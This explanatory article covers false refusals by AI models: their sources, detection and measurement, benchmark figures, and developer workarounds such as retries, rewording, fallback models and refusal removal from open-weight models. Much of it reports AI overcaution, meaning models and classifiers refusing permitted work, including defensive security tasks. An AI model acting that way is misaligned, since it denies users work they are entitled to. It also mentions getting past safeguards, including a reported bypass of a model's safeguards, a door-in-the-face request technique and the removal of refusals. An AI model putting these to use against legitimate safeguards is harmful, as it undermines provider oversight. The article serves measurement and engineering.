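# How developers work around false refusals by AI models: wrappers, fallback models and fine-tuned open-weight models

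## What false refusals are and where they come from

Companies that offer AI models train them to decline certain requests, and several also run filters that can stop a request or an answer. These measures block legitimate work as well as dangerous requests. Developers who build software on the models work around this in ways that range from adding a few lines of code that retry the request to training their own models.

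In November 2026 the product engineer who writes the blog techtipsy described a typical case. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was responsible for. It found an oversight that could be fixed by changing one line, but when he told it to go ahead, Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Customers can apply for an exemption from the safeguards, but he objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model running on servers in the EU, to help him confirm the flaw, fix it and check the fix.

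A *refusal* is a response in which a model, or a filter around it, declines to do what the user asked. A *false refusal*, or *over-refusal*, is a refusal of a request that the provider's own policy allows. Developers usually reach a provider's model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their program send text to the provider and receive the model's response and some data about it. Between the program and the model they can put a *wrapper*, code that inspects, changes or repeats requests. A *fallback* means sending a refused request to a different model, as the engineer did with GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 is an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and alter within the terms of the licence. The exemption he turned down is a form of *verified access*, in which a provider loosens some safeguards for customers after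 checking their identity and purpose.

Whether the engineer met a false refusal depends on Anthropic's policy, not his intentions. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as a benign use of its model Claude Fable 5, and says any blocks there are likely false positives. The engineer doesn't name the model he used, but his one-line fix counts as benign under that list. Claude also refused to help him find out whether attackers could adapt public attack code for use against his service. Anthropic classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and intends to block it on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to trustworthy users, so that refusal is policy, even if it frustrates an honest defender. Other cases are less clear. Anthropic expects to allow many "low-risk" requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but still blocks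 a large fraction of them.

### Three places where a refusal can arise

Refusals look much alike to the person who receives them. In the single-author preprint *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) traces them to three sources: a provider-side classifier that stops the request before or during generation, the model itself, which writes a refusal, and a filter that withholds the finished output.

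A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and can stop them regardless of what the main model would have said. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the developer receives such a stop as a technically successful response whose *stop reason*, the field that records why generation ended, is "refusal". Another field usually names the policy area: cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's internal reasoning, or a general category for everything else. For every area except reasoning extraction, Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger the classifier. An innocent program can also trigger a refusal for reasoning extraction, because a common cause is a request for output with a field named "reasoning". If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer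 receives a fragment, which Anthropic advises discarding.

A *model-written refusal* is ordinary text that the main model produces instead of an answer. Models learn to refuse in training, and their refusals seem to depend on wording more than one might expect. Jordan cites Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and Zhao and colleagues, who found that models encode a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. If these findings hold for the large commercial models, a request's phrasing can trigger a refusal even when the model encodes the request as low in harm.

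An output filter works on the finished answer. The model may have done everything the developer asked, and the provider withholds the result.

What a developer can do about a refusal depends on whether it came from the model, a classifier or an output filter. A model reads the whole conversation, so a statement of purpose, a narrower question or different standing instructions may change what it writes. The developer can't directly control a classifier but can change the text it screens, which Anthropic recommends for the reasoning category. For other categories, Anthropic usually advises sending the same request to another Claude model, which can normally answer because the company sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area. If an output filter blocked the response, the developer can ask for a different output or switch to another service. An open-weight model on the developer's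 own machines runs without the provider's classifier and output filter, so the only refusals left are those the model learned in training.

Developers therefore need to identify the cause of a refusal before choosing a workaround. Otherwise, a team can spend a week rewriting prompts when a classifier is reacting to the topic, or pay for a second provider when adding one sentence to the prompt would have been enough to get an answer from the model.

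### How refusals divide between classifier and model

The best count of where refusals occur comes from an appendix to Jordan's preprint. Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks, whose makers had labelled 5,914 of them benign, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Jordan sent each prompt once, in a fresh conversation, to each of six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two *judge models*, models that label another model's responses, then marked each reply as a refusal or as some degree of compliance. Neither judge came from the same company as the model being tested, and a reply counted as a refusal only when both judges agreed. Jordan logged classifier stops separately, using the stop reasons, error codes and block reasons that the APIs returned.

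For Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's larger models, the classifier stopped 794 requests (10.4% of all prompts), 517 of which were labeled benign. The model wrote another 790 refusals, so the classifier accounted for about half of the total. Jordan writes that the stopped requests never reached the model, but the classifier can also step in during generation, so this may not be true of all of them. The classifier's share was larger on benign prompts, at roughly 62%, based on its 517 stops and about 320 written refusals estimated from the rates for individual benchmarks. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 benign prompts, the classifier stopped 17.4% and the model refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the refusals.

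The share of refusals that come from classifiers varies widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote 1,990 refusals and had no classifier stops. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 stops and 1,029 written refusals, while Google's two models had 38 and 19 stops. Output filters triggered only four times in 45,984 conversations. The overall refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard, 23.6% for Opus 5 and 32.8% for Haiku 4.5, don't show this difference in source. Haiku 4.5's refusals are the model's own replies, which developers may be able to change by adding context, whereas nearly three in four of Opus 5's refusals come from a classifier that does not take part in the conversation.

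These counts are weak evidence of how often a working developer meets a refusal. Each prompt went to each model only once, and many of the benign prompts come from collections of requests chosen because they seem unsafe but are not. The benign labels also come from those collections, and a provider's policy may prohibit some of the prompts. On XSTest, one of the older collections, the classifier and model together refused only 1.6% of prompts to Opus 5, so the errors that early benchmarks tested for have become rare. Refusals are still common on the newer collections. On FalseReject, the classifier stopped 13.0% of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 15.7%.

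### Why providers accept false refusals

A safety classifier can be thought of as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks and intervening when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of dangerous and harmless requests overlap, especially in security and biology, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A provider that lowers the threshold therefore catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones.

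Because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones, catching a few more dangerous requests can mean refusing many more harmless ones. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are dangerous. A threshold that catches 90 of them and 1% of the rest stops about 10,000 harmless requests. If the provider lowers the threshold to catch 99, and the share of harmless requests stopped rises to 3%, it stops nine more dangerous requests and about 20,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single missed request could do.

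Anthropic openly accepted more false refusals in exchange for safety with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to a small group of partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to flag even requests it knows are likely benign, so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, so many people were moved to a weaker model rather than refused outright.

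Complaints began within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the downgrade, although it went through normally by the time the article appeared. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first.

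False refusals can also hinder defensive security work. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in mid-June, when the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. When the model returned on 1 July, security researcher Katie Moussouris's company, Luta Security, published *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. The company welcomed the model's return but objected to guardrails that "trip over defensive work and fall back to weaker models", complaining that defenders now had to move more slowly than attackers. Anthropic conceded that its new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

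In its launch post, Anthropic put these interventions at less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is hard to compare with the complaints because it counts correct interventions along with mistaken ones. It also averages over all users, so it doesn't show how much more often a security engineer may trigger a classifier than a person who drafts letters. The figure also predates the July classifier. Outside testing found a higher rate for a different kind of use. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) cites tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Many of the refused questions were presumably about biology or chemistry, since Anthropic at first sent most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8.

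Anthropic has since loosened the threshold in some areas. In August it announced a retuned biology classifier that triggers on far fewer benign requests. By September it claimed 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

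False refusals probably remain a particular problem in security work. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, and says it does so in the categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories were biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction, but not cyber harm. The engineer's one-line fix failed two months later.

The easiest responses to a false refusal are to reword the request, add missing context or apply for verified access. Next, the developer can fall back to another model, or to several in order (a *fallback chain*), perhaps through a *gateway*, which is software that gives one interface to many providers' models and routes requests among them. A further step is to run an open-weight model on the developer's own machines. If that model also refuses, the developer can change it by *fine-tuning*, which is further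 training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or by *refusal removal*, which alters the model so that it refuses almost nothing. One family of refusal-removal methods is called abliteration.

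## How to detect and count refusals

Before developers can work around a refusal, their software has to detect it. Some refusals come as a marker inside a successful response and others as an error. When the model writes the refusal itself, the response often has no marker.

### Signals in the API response

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers stops a request, the API returns an HTTP status code of 200, which means that the server handled the request, rather than a code in the 400s, which would mean that it rejected the request. The program therefore has to check the stop reason and policy area inside the response. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, these fields arrive at the end if the program streams the answer, receiving it piece by piece, so the user may already have read part of it. If the developer sends requests in bulk as a batch, Anthropic marks the result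 of a refused request "succeeded".

Other providers turn some refusals into errors. Google does so in the interface described in its *Safety settings*, but not in the one described in its *Safety and content filters*. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, signals filtered prompts and filtered answers differently, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a developer reports receiving an error for a flagged prompt on OpenAI's own API.

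| Interface | What the filter stopped | How the refusal arrives | What to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages API | Prompt or answer | Status 200 | `stop_reason` is `refusal`; `stop_details` gives the policy area |
| OpenAI API | Prompt | Error | `code` is `invalid_prompt` |
| Google Interactions API | Prompt or answer | Status 400 | `code` is `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` |
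| Google generateContent | Prompt | Field in the response | `blockReason` inside `promptFeedback` |
| Google generateContent | Answer | Field in the response, with the text removed | `finishReason` is `SAFETY` or another filter code |
| Azure OpenAI | Prompt | Status 400 | `code` is `content_filter` |
| Azure OpenAI | Answer | Status 200, with little or no text | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` |

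Monitoring that counts only failed HTTP requests misses every signal in the table that comes with status 200, as well as refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. An error-rate dashboard would have shown few or none of the nearly 1,600 refusals by Claude Opus 5 and its classifier in Jordan's screen. The refusals that do appear on such a dashboard are mixed with ordinary bugs, because a malformed request also returns a 400 error, so the program has to log the error code as well as the status.

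An error may also be caused by earlier traffic rather than by the request that received it. OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to some models after suspicious cybersecurity traffic, and later requests fail with the code `cyber_policy`. If the developer has not given each end user a separate identifier, one user can cause the whole organisation to lose access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company also sometimes holds back a streamed answer while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the request stops and no text appears.

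An empty reply may mean that the model reached its token limit rather than that it refused. The limit caps how much text a model can generate, and OpenAI's reasoning models use part of it for reasoning that the developer does not see. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text when the limit was below 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5 mini returned none when it was below 2,048. A program that counts every empty reply as a refusal would therefore overcount refusals when the developer sets the limit too low.

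A fall in refusals can be misleading too. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and puts an error message in the field that normally holds the filter's results. A team that counts only filter flags would mistake the outage for an improvement.

### Refusals that are only text

Model-written refusals are the hardest to detect because the response looks like any other, with status 200 and a normal stop reason. OpenAI's Responses API marks some of them with a content type separate from the one for text. OpenAI says programs can detect safety refusals when developers use Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model's answer follow a format they define. Without such a marker, the developer has to classify the text.

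The cheap method is phrase matching, which compares the start of a reply with a list of stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". The alternative is to ask a judge model whether the user got what they asked for. Jordan compared the two methods on the same replies and found large differences in both directions. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% by the judges. For Opus 5 it gave 7.0%, against 11.5%. (The Opus 5 figures seem to leave out requests that the classifier stopped, since 790 written refusals are 11.5% of the other 6,870 prompts.)

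The matcher overcounts GPT-5 mini's refusals and undercounts Opus 5's because the two models open their replies differently. GPT-5 mini often starts with a refusal phrase and then answers, so the matcher counts those answers as refusals. Opus 5 tends to start its refusals conversationally, without a stock phrase, so the matcher counts them as answers. Adding phrases to the list would catch more of Opus 5's refusals but would also flag more answers that contain those phrases.

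A team that switched from GPT-5 mini to Opus 5 and relied on phrase matching would have seen written refusals on these prompts fall by 79%, while the judges' count fell by 45%. The number of mistakes on individual replies may be larger than either gap suggests, because missed refusals and false flags partly cancel out in a total.

Judges need a precise definition of a refusal. Jordan's judges label each reply complied, partial, refused or clarify. They count an answer full of warnings as complied if the substance is there, and an offer to do a different task as refused. Correcting a false premise counts as complied if the user wanted information, but as refused if the user wanted the model to write something and it did not. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. A reply that withholds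 the core of an answer is "partial" under the first scheme and might be an indirect refusal under the second, so refusal rates from different judges are comparable only if the definitions match.

To check the judges, Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, most of them chosen because a judge was likely to get them wrong. The two judges gave different labels to 11 replies. On the other 89, their shared label matched Jordan's 81 times, and in seven of the eight mismatches the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it an answer. Judges seem to overcount refusals somewhat, at least on difficult replies. Because only one person labelled the replies, the check can't show how much of the disagreement comes from Jordan's own reading.

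A safety filter can also block a judge model's output. When a Gemini model served as judge, Google's filter sometimes returned an empty string instead of a label. Jordan retried with a shorter excerpt of the reply and, if that failed, recorded the label as missing. Code that treats a blank label as "not refused" would hide the missing labels for replies on the most sensitive topics.

Two judges also add two model calls for every reply. Unless the volume is small, it makes sense to run the phrase matcher on everything and the judges on a random sample. The sample has to include replies the matcher did not flag, so that the team can estimate how many refusals the matcher misses.

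### From flags to a refusal rate

Refusals are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a product makes 100,000 calls and the model refuses 2% of them. A detector catches 90% of the refusals and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 refusals and 980 of the 98,000 answers, so about 65% of its 2,780 flags are correct. If the product automatically resends every flagged request, it discards 980 good answers and still misses 200 refusals.

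The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common refusals are. If the model refused only 0.5% of calls, the same detector would raise 1,445 flags, and 31% of them would be correct.

The flags also overstate the refusal rate, at 2.78% instead of 2%. A team can correct for this if it has measured the detector on a labelled sample. Let *f* be the share of replies flagged, *c* the share of refusals that the detector catches and *w* the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The refusal rate *r* is then

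r = (f − w) / (c − w) = (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.02.

The correction works only while *c* and *w* stay the same, and Jordan's figures suggest that they change with the model. Suppose the team moves to a model that also refuses 2% of calls, but the detector wrongly flags 3% of its answers. The detector now flags 4.74% of replies, and the old correction gives a refusal rate of 4.2%, more than double the real one. The team has to measure *c* and *w* again after every change of model.

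### Telling false refusals from justified ones

An accurate refusal rate does not show whether the refusals were mistakes. For example, if a provider's policy prohibits 100 of 10,000 requests, one model might refuse 95 of the prohibited requests and 105 permitted ones, while another refuses 20 prohibited requests and 180 permitted ones. Both have a refusal rate of 2%, but the second is worse because it refuses more permitted requests and answers more prohibited ones.

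The trade-off between the two kinds of error also appears across models. The blog post *The Refusal Audit* cites an OR-Bench test of 32 models in which safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.89). A drop in refusals may therefore mean that a model accepts more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between users. The same post cites an MIT study in which one model declined 11% of questions from less-educated, non-native English speakers, against 3.6% for a control group.

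To separate false refusals from justified ones, people have to compare a sample of refused requests with a written policy. *The Refusal Audit* recommends that reviewers decide from the prompt alone whether the assistant should have helped. It also recommends sampling by category, such as medical, legal or security, because a random sample would come mostly from a few busy categories. For Anthropic's classifier stops, reviewers can do a first sort by the policy area in the response without extra work.

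A team that oversamples small categories has to weight the results by category size. Say that 1,800 refusals concern billing and 200 concern security, and reviewers label 100 of each. They find that 20% of the billing sample and 80% of the security sample are false refusals. The plain average is 50%, but the weighted figure is (360 + 160) / 2,000, or 26%.

Two reviewers should label each request independently, since people disagree even about cases that researchers designed to be clear. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests audio models on speech that sounds harmful until one hears the background, such as an emergency response. Three annotators checked a tenth of the recordings and judged 95.3% of them benign in context, with 90.7% agreement. In a product, disagreement between reviewers often points to a vague rule. As *The Refusal Audit* notes, a policy that only forbids medical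 advice doesn't make clear whether the assistant should answer a clinician's question about a drug. A rule that lists when to help and when to decline is easier for reviewers to apply.

The results should be reported as two rates, because a model can wrongly refuse benign requests or fail to refuse harmful ones. Yang and colleagues define the over-refusal rate as the share of benign requests that a model refuses, and the true-refusal rate as the share of harmful requests that it refuses. They also combine the two into one score, the harmonic mean of the true-refusal rate and the share of benign requests not refused, which is low if either is low. In their results, Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio had almost the same over-refusal rate, 17.8% and 18.0%, but combined scores of 82.8 and 54.8. These figures imply that Qwen2-Audio refused about 83% of the harmful recordings and MiMo-Audio only about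 41%.

Reviewing refusals shows what share of them are false, but not how many harmful requests the model answered. To measure that, a team also has to review answered requests, and harmful ones may be too rare for a random sample to find. If one answered request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Testing the model on a fixed set of harmful prompts is more practical.

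Such a test has to count classifier stops as well as written refusals. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Jordan found that Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7% of the prompts and the classifier stopped another 34.6%. Together they declined 94.3%, but counting only the written refusals would make the model look poorly protected.

### Counting refusals in agents

An agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, may call the model dozens of times, and one refusal can spoil the result. If the model refuses 1% of calls and each call is independent, a 50-call task has a 39.5% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.99^50), and a 200-call task has an 87% chance. To keep that chance below 5% for a 50-call task, the refusal rate per call would have to be about 0.1%.

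In practice, calls within a task are not independent, because they share a topic and often a conversation. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue if the program carries on after a classifier stop without removing or rewording the part that caused it. This concentrates refusals in fewer tasks. In 1,000 tasks of 50 calls each, a 1% refusal rate means 500 refusals. If they come in runs of ten within a task, they affect at most 50 tasks, or 5%, compared with about 395 if the calls were independent. The per-call rate is 1% in both cases, so the developer has to attach a task identifier to every refusal and count the tasks affected.

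Some refusals inside a task go unnoticed. For example, an agent checks 40 files for security flaws, making a separate model call for each. A classifier stops one call, and the API returns status 200 with no text. If the code reads only the text, it records no findings for that file, and the agent reports that it has checked all 40. A model-written refusal can have the same effect when the code searches the reply for a list of flaws and finds none.

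An agent framework can report success even when the model refused. In the guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic explains that a result marked as a success also carries a stop reason, which can be "refusal". That stop reason comes from the final message, so it may not reveal an earlier refusal. In Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, the session goes idle after a refused turn, and the stop reason can be `end_turn`, which normally means that the model finished. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check the separate refusal details as well, though these can be empty even on a refused turn.

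OpenAI also provides a safety alert, which a program retrieves separately from the response. One field in the alert shows whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, but it does not confirm that the response stopped.

Since each of these fields can miss a refusal, it is safest to check the work itself. In the 40-file example, the program could require a non-empty review of each file, stating what the model examined, before it accepts the agent's report.

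### Which over-refusal benchmarks still separate models

Public benchmarks let developers compare models before they have any traffic to sample. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that look similar, to find models that react to alarming words. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 synthetic prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of them. FalseReject's makers generated its prompts from graphs of linked entities and, according to Maskey and colleagues, also used such prompts for fine-tuning. The table gives the share of benign prompts that each of six models refused in writing in Jordan's August 2026 test. A second row for Opus 5 also includes its classifier stops.

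| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 with classifier stops | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

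XSTest no longer separates these models. The best and worst differ by six prompts out of 250, and three models refused only one prompt each. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject still show large differences, but the ranking depends on what counts as a refusal. Opus 5 has the lowest rate of written refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, but when its classifier stops are included, only Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini have higher rates. That comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 5 because the table omits the other models' few classifier stops.

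A model's rank on these prompts may also differ from its rank on a particular product's traffic. *The Refusal Audit* suggests teams collect 200 to 500 prompts that their own assistant should never refuse and run them against every new model or prompt. A set of that size can reveal a large change in the refusal rate but not a small one, because with 300 prompts, a rise from 2% to 4% is only six more refusals.

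## Getting an answer from the same provider

A developer who gets a false refusal can try four things before leaving the provider: resend the request, reword it, change a filter setting or apply for verified access. A wrapper can resend or reword the request automatically within seconds. Whoever runs the account has to decide whether to change a setting or apply for access, and an application can take weeks.

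### Repeating the request

A retry wrapper sends a request, checks whether the response is usable and, if not, resends the request, up to a fixed limit. JOBifAI, a short comedy game about a job interview, used one. The player can type anything, and a model must reply in JSON, a text format the game's code can read, choosing an outcome from a list and adding a sentence of story. ZenML's *Implementing Effective Safety Filters in a Game-Based LLM Application* (2025), which summarizes a January 2025 article, reports that about 75% of requests succeeded with one attempt, 90% with up to two and 99% with up to three.

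These figures are the developers' impressions from playtesting, not measurements. They are also old, since the game came out on Steam on 8 December 2024, according to Deku Deals' *JOBifAI*, a price-tracking page. It isn't clear which model the playtesters used. One version of the game lets players supply their own access to a model, and its download page, OK Feather's *JOBifAI*, lists Groq as the default hosting company, but the playtesters may have used a different setup.

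The failures look independent. If each attempt has a 25% chance of failing regardless of earlier attempts, 75% of requests succeed on the first attempt, 94% within two (1 − 0.25²) and 98% within three (1 − 0.25³). If a tenth of requests failed every time, retries could not push the success rate above 90%.

But only some of these failures were refusals. The model also produced malformed JSON, or valid JSON with the wrong structure, and a second attempt often fixes these mistakes. The API returned the same 400 error for malformed JSON and for a stop by the safety filter, so the success rates don't separate the two. If the impressions are right, at most about 1% of requests were refused on all three attempts, but it isn't known how many were refused at first and then answered on a retry.

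Retrying adds few calls when failures are random. At these rates, a quarter of requests need a second call and a tenth need a third, for an average of 1.35 calls per request, or about 1.5 extra calls for each request rescued. However, a hostile player can raise the bill by typing things that set off the filter, because the game sends each one up to three times. The makers also handled some bad input within the story. If a player asks about making explosives, the secretary calls security and the game ends.

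Jordan's preprint is a better test because it looks at refusals alone. Jordan took every prompt that a model had refused in writing in the first screen, left out the harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times in fresh conversations. Most were benign and some were controversial. A prompt counted as mixed if the two judges agreed on at least three of the four replies and those replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal. Only about 10% of cases (400 of 3,941) were mixed, ranging from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

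These shares are uncertain for two reasons. The judges disagreed most about borderline replies, which are also the most likely to change from one attempt to the next, and Jordan excluded 577 cases that had too few agreed labels. Under other defensible rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule, every model's share is between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore treats the shares as order-of-magnitude estimates and warns against using them to rank models. The unmixed group may also include prompts that a model refused once and then answered four times, for which a retry would have worked. Jordan doesn't report how many there were, but concludes that a first refusal is usually stable.

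A single retry usually fails even on a mixed prompt. When Jordan sent the mixed prompts again, the models complied 23.1% of the time, down from 42.3% in the samples used to select them. Suppose a product has 1,000 refused requests, of which 100 are mixed with a 23% chance of success per attempt, while the model refuses the other 900 every time. Retrying each request up to three times would rescue about 54 of them and take about 2,940 calls, or 54 calls per rescue, compared with 1.5 in JOBifAI.

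The reason seems to be that chance affects a model's wording more than its decision to answer or refuse. Opus 5 almost never used the same wording twice when replying to an opinion question in Jordan's main experiment, yet it gave a mix of answers and refusals to only about 10% of the benchmark prompts it had refused. GPT-5.6 Sol gives developers less variation to exploit, since 23.3% of its pairs of replies to the same opinion question were identical.

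Retries probably help even less when a classifier stops the prompt before the model writes anything, because the classifier gets the same text again. If the classifier stopped an answer partway through, the next answer will differ but still be on the same topic.

### What rewording can change

A rewording wrapper changes the text of a refused request before resending it. It can apply fixed rules, such as adding a description of the product, or use another model to write a new version. Whether this works depends on what caused the refusal, which might be a particular word, a claim about the user, or what the user asked for.

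*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines the words and claims in requests from real security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, analysed 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They used three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The paper treats every refusal as a mistake because the contest is a sanctioned exercise, although a provider's policy may prohibit some of the requests no matter who sends them.

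The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They most often refused requests for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing off weak settings, and for malware analysis (34.3%). They refused 22.7% of requests for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other prompts. Claiming authorisation didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the contest, the defending team or permission to do the work, against 11.6% of the rest. Prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation were refused 50.0% of the time, compared with 28.7% for attack vocabulary alone. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, or as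 a familiar trick for talking a model out of its safeguards (jailbreaking).

These figures are rough because the authors used phrase matching, which counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any listed phrase, even a warning that something could be misused. When three of them labelled 200 replies by hand, they counted 35.0% as refusals, while the software flagged 50.0%. The software and the hand labels agreed on 80.0% of replies. Together, these figures imply that 35 of the software's 100 flags were wrong. Helpful answers about exploits are more likely to carry misuse warnings than helpful answers about log files, so the method may exaggerate the effect of attack vocabulary as well as the overall refusal rate.

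Most of the comparisons also show only correlation. The paper calls the neutral prompts "semantically equivalent" but reports no test that replaced the attack vocabulary while keeping the task the same. A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something riskier. Some groups are also very small. The published percentages fit 118 prompts with attack vocabulary, only ten of which also claimed authorisation, so the 50.0% refusal rate probably represents five refusals out of ten.

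The paper tested claims of authorisation by having a model remove them from the prompts. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of roughly ten replies. Some of the fall could be due to chance, because the paper doesn't report sending the original prompts again unchanged. The one published rewrite also changes how the student describes the purpose. The result is a reason to doubt that stating authorisation helps, but only weak evidence that leaving it out does.

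Campbell and colleagues also found that keywords alone predict refusals poorly. They trained software to predict refusals and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one (0.5 is guessing). It scored 0.572 using only attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation, and 0.827 using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a whole prompt's meaning. The keyword score is low partly because the listed words are rare. By the same arithmetic as before, about 255 of the 291 refused prompts contained none of them, so a wrapper that swaps alarming words for neutral ones would have nothing to swap in most cases.

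Having a good cause doesn't seem to reduce refusals either. Jordan compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they would benefit other people or the person asking. Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that helped others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Changing what the request asks for had a much larger effect. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, and had a model rewrite each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan then sent each rewrite four times to the model that had refused the original. In 263 of the 265 cases, the judges did not agree that any of the four replies was a refusal. Jordan would have expected only about 29 such cases if rewriting had made no difference. Of the other two rewrites, the model refused one in one of its four samples,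 and a classifier blocked the other.

This result is less useful to developers than it sounds. All 265 originals came from the mixed group, so the result isn't direct evidence about the other refusals, most of which Jordan considers stable. The rewrites also changed what was requested, and a company whose software has to produce a working script can't ship an explanation of scripts instead. Jordan didn't test rewrites that request the same thing in different words, which is what most developers want from rewording.

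Where an explanation is enough, though, asking for one instead is easy and honest. If employees only need to recognise a type of fraud, their help tool could ask the model how the fraud works rather than request a sample fraudulent message.

Jordan's main experiment instead tested asking for less after a refusal. Social psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone who has turned down a large request is more likely to agree to a smaller one. The 60 small requests asked for a critical opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time when first sent an exaggerated version, which it usually declined. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. No model improved significantly on refused benchmark prompts, most of which ask for something usable, so the technique isn't a general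 remedy for false refusals.

Sometimes material that the task doesn't need triggers a false refusal. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that encoded data, including the long identifiers that the version-control program Git gives to saved changes, can mistakenly set off classifiers meant to stop work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Very long and complicated standing instructions can also set them off. Anthropic advises developers to leave out encoded data when it isn't essential and to keep instructions simple. For example, a program that summarises code changes can drop the identifiers without altering its request. The advice covers an older model, and newer classifiers may react to other things.

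### What the wrapper should do

Since retries and rewording fix different failures, a wrapper needs to identify the failure first. A reasonable set of rules would be:

| What came back | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|
| Timeout, server error or malformed output | Repeats the same request, up to three attempts in all |
| Classifier stop | Removes data the task doesn't need and tries once more; if there is none, stops |
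| Model-written refusal | Starts a new conversation, adds true context that the request lacked, and tries once |
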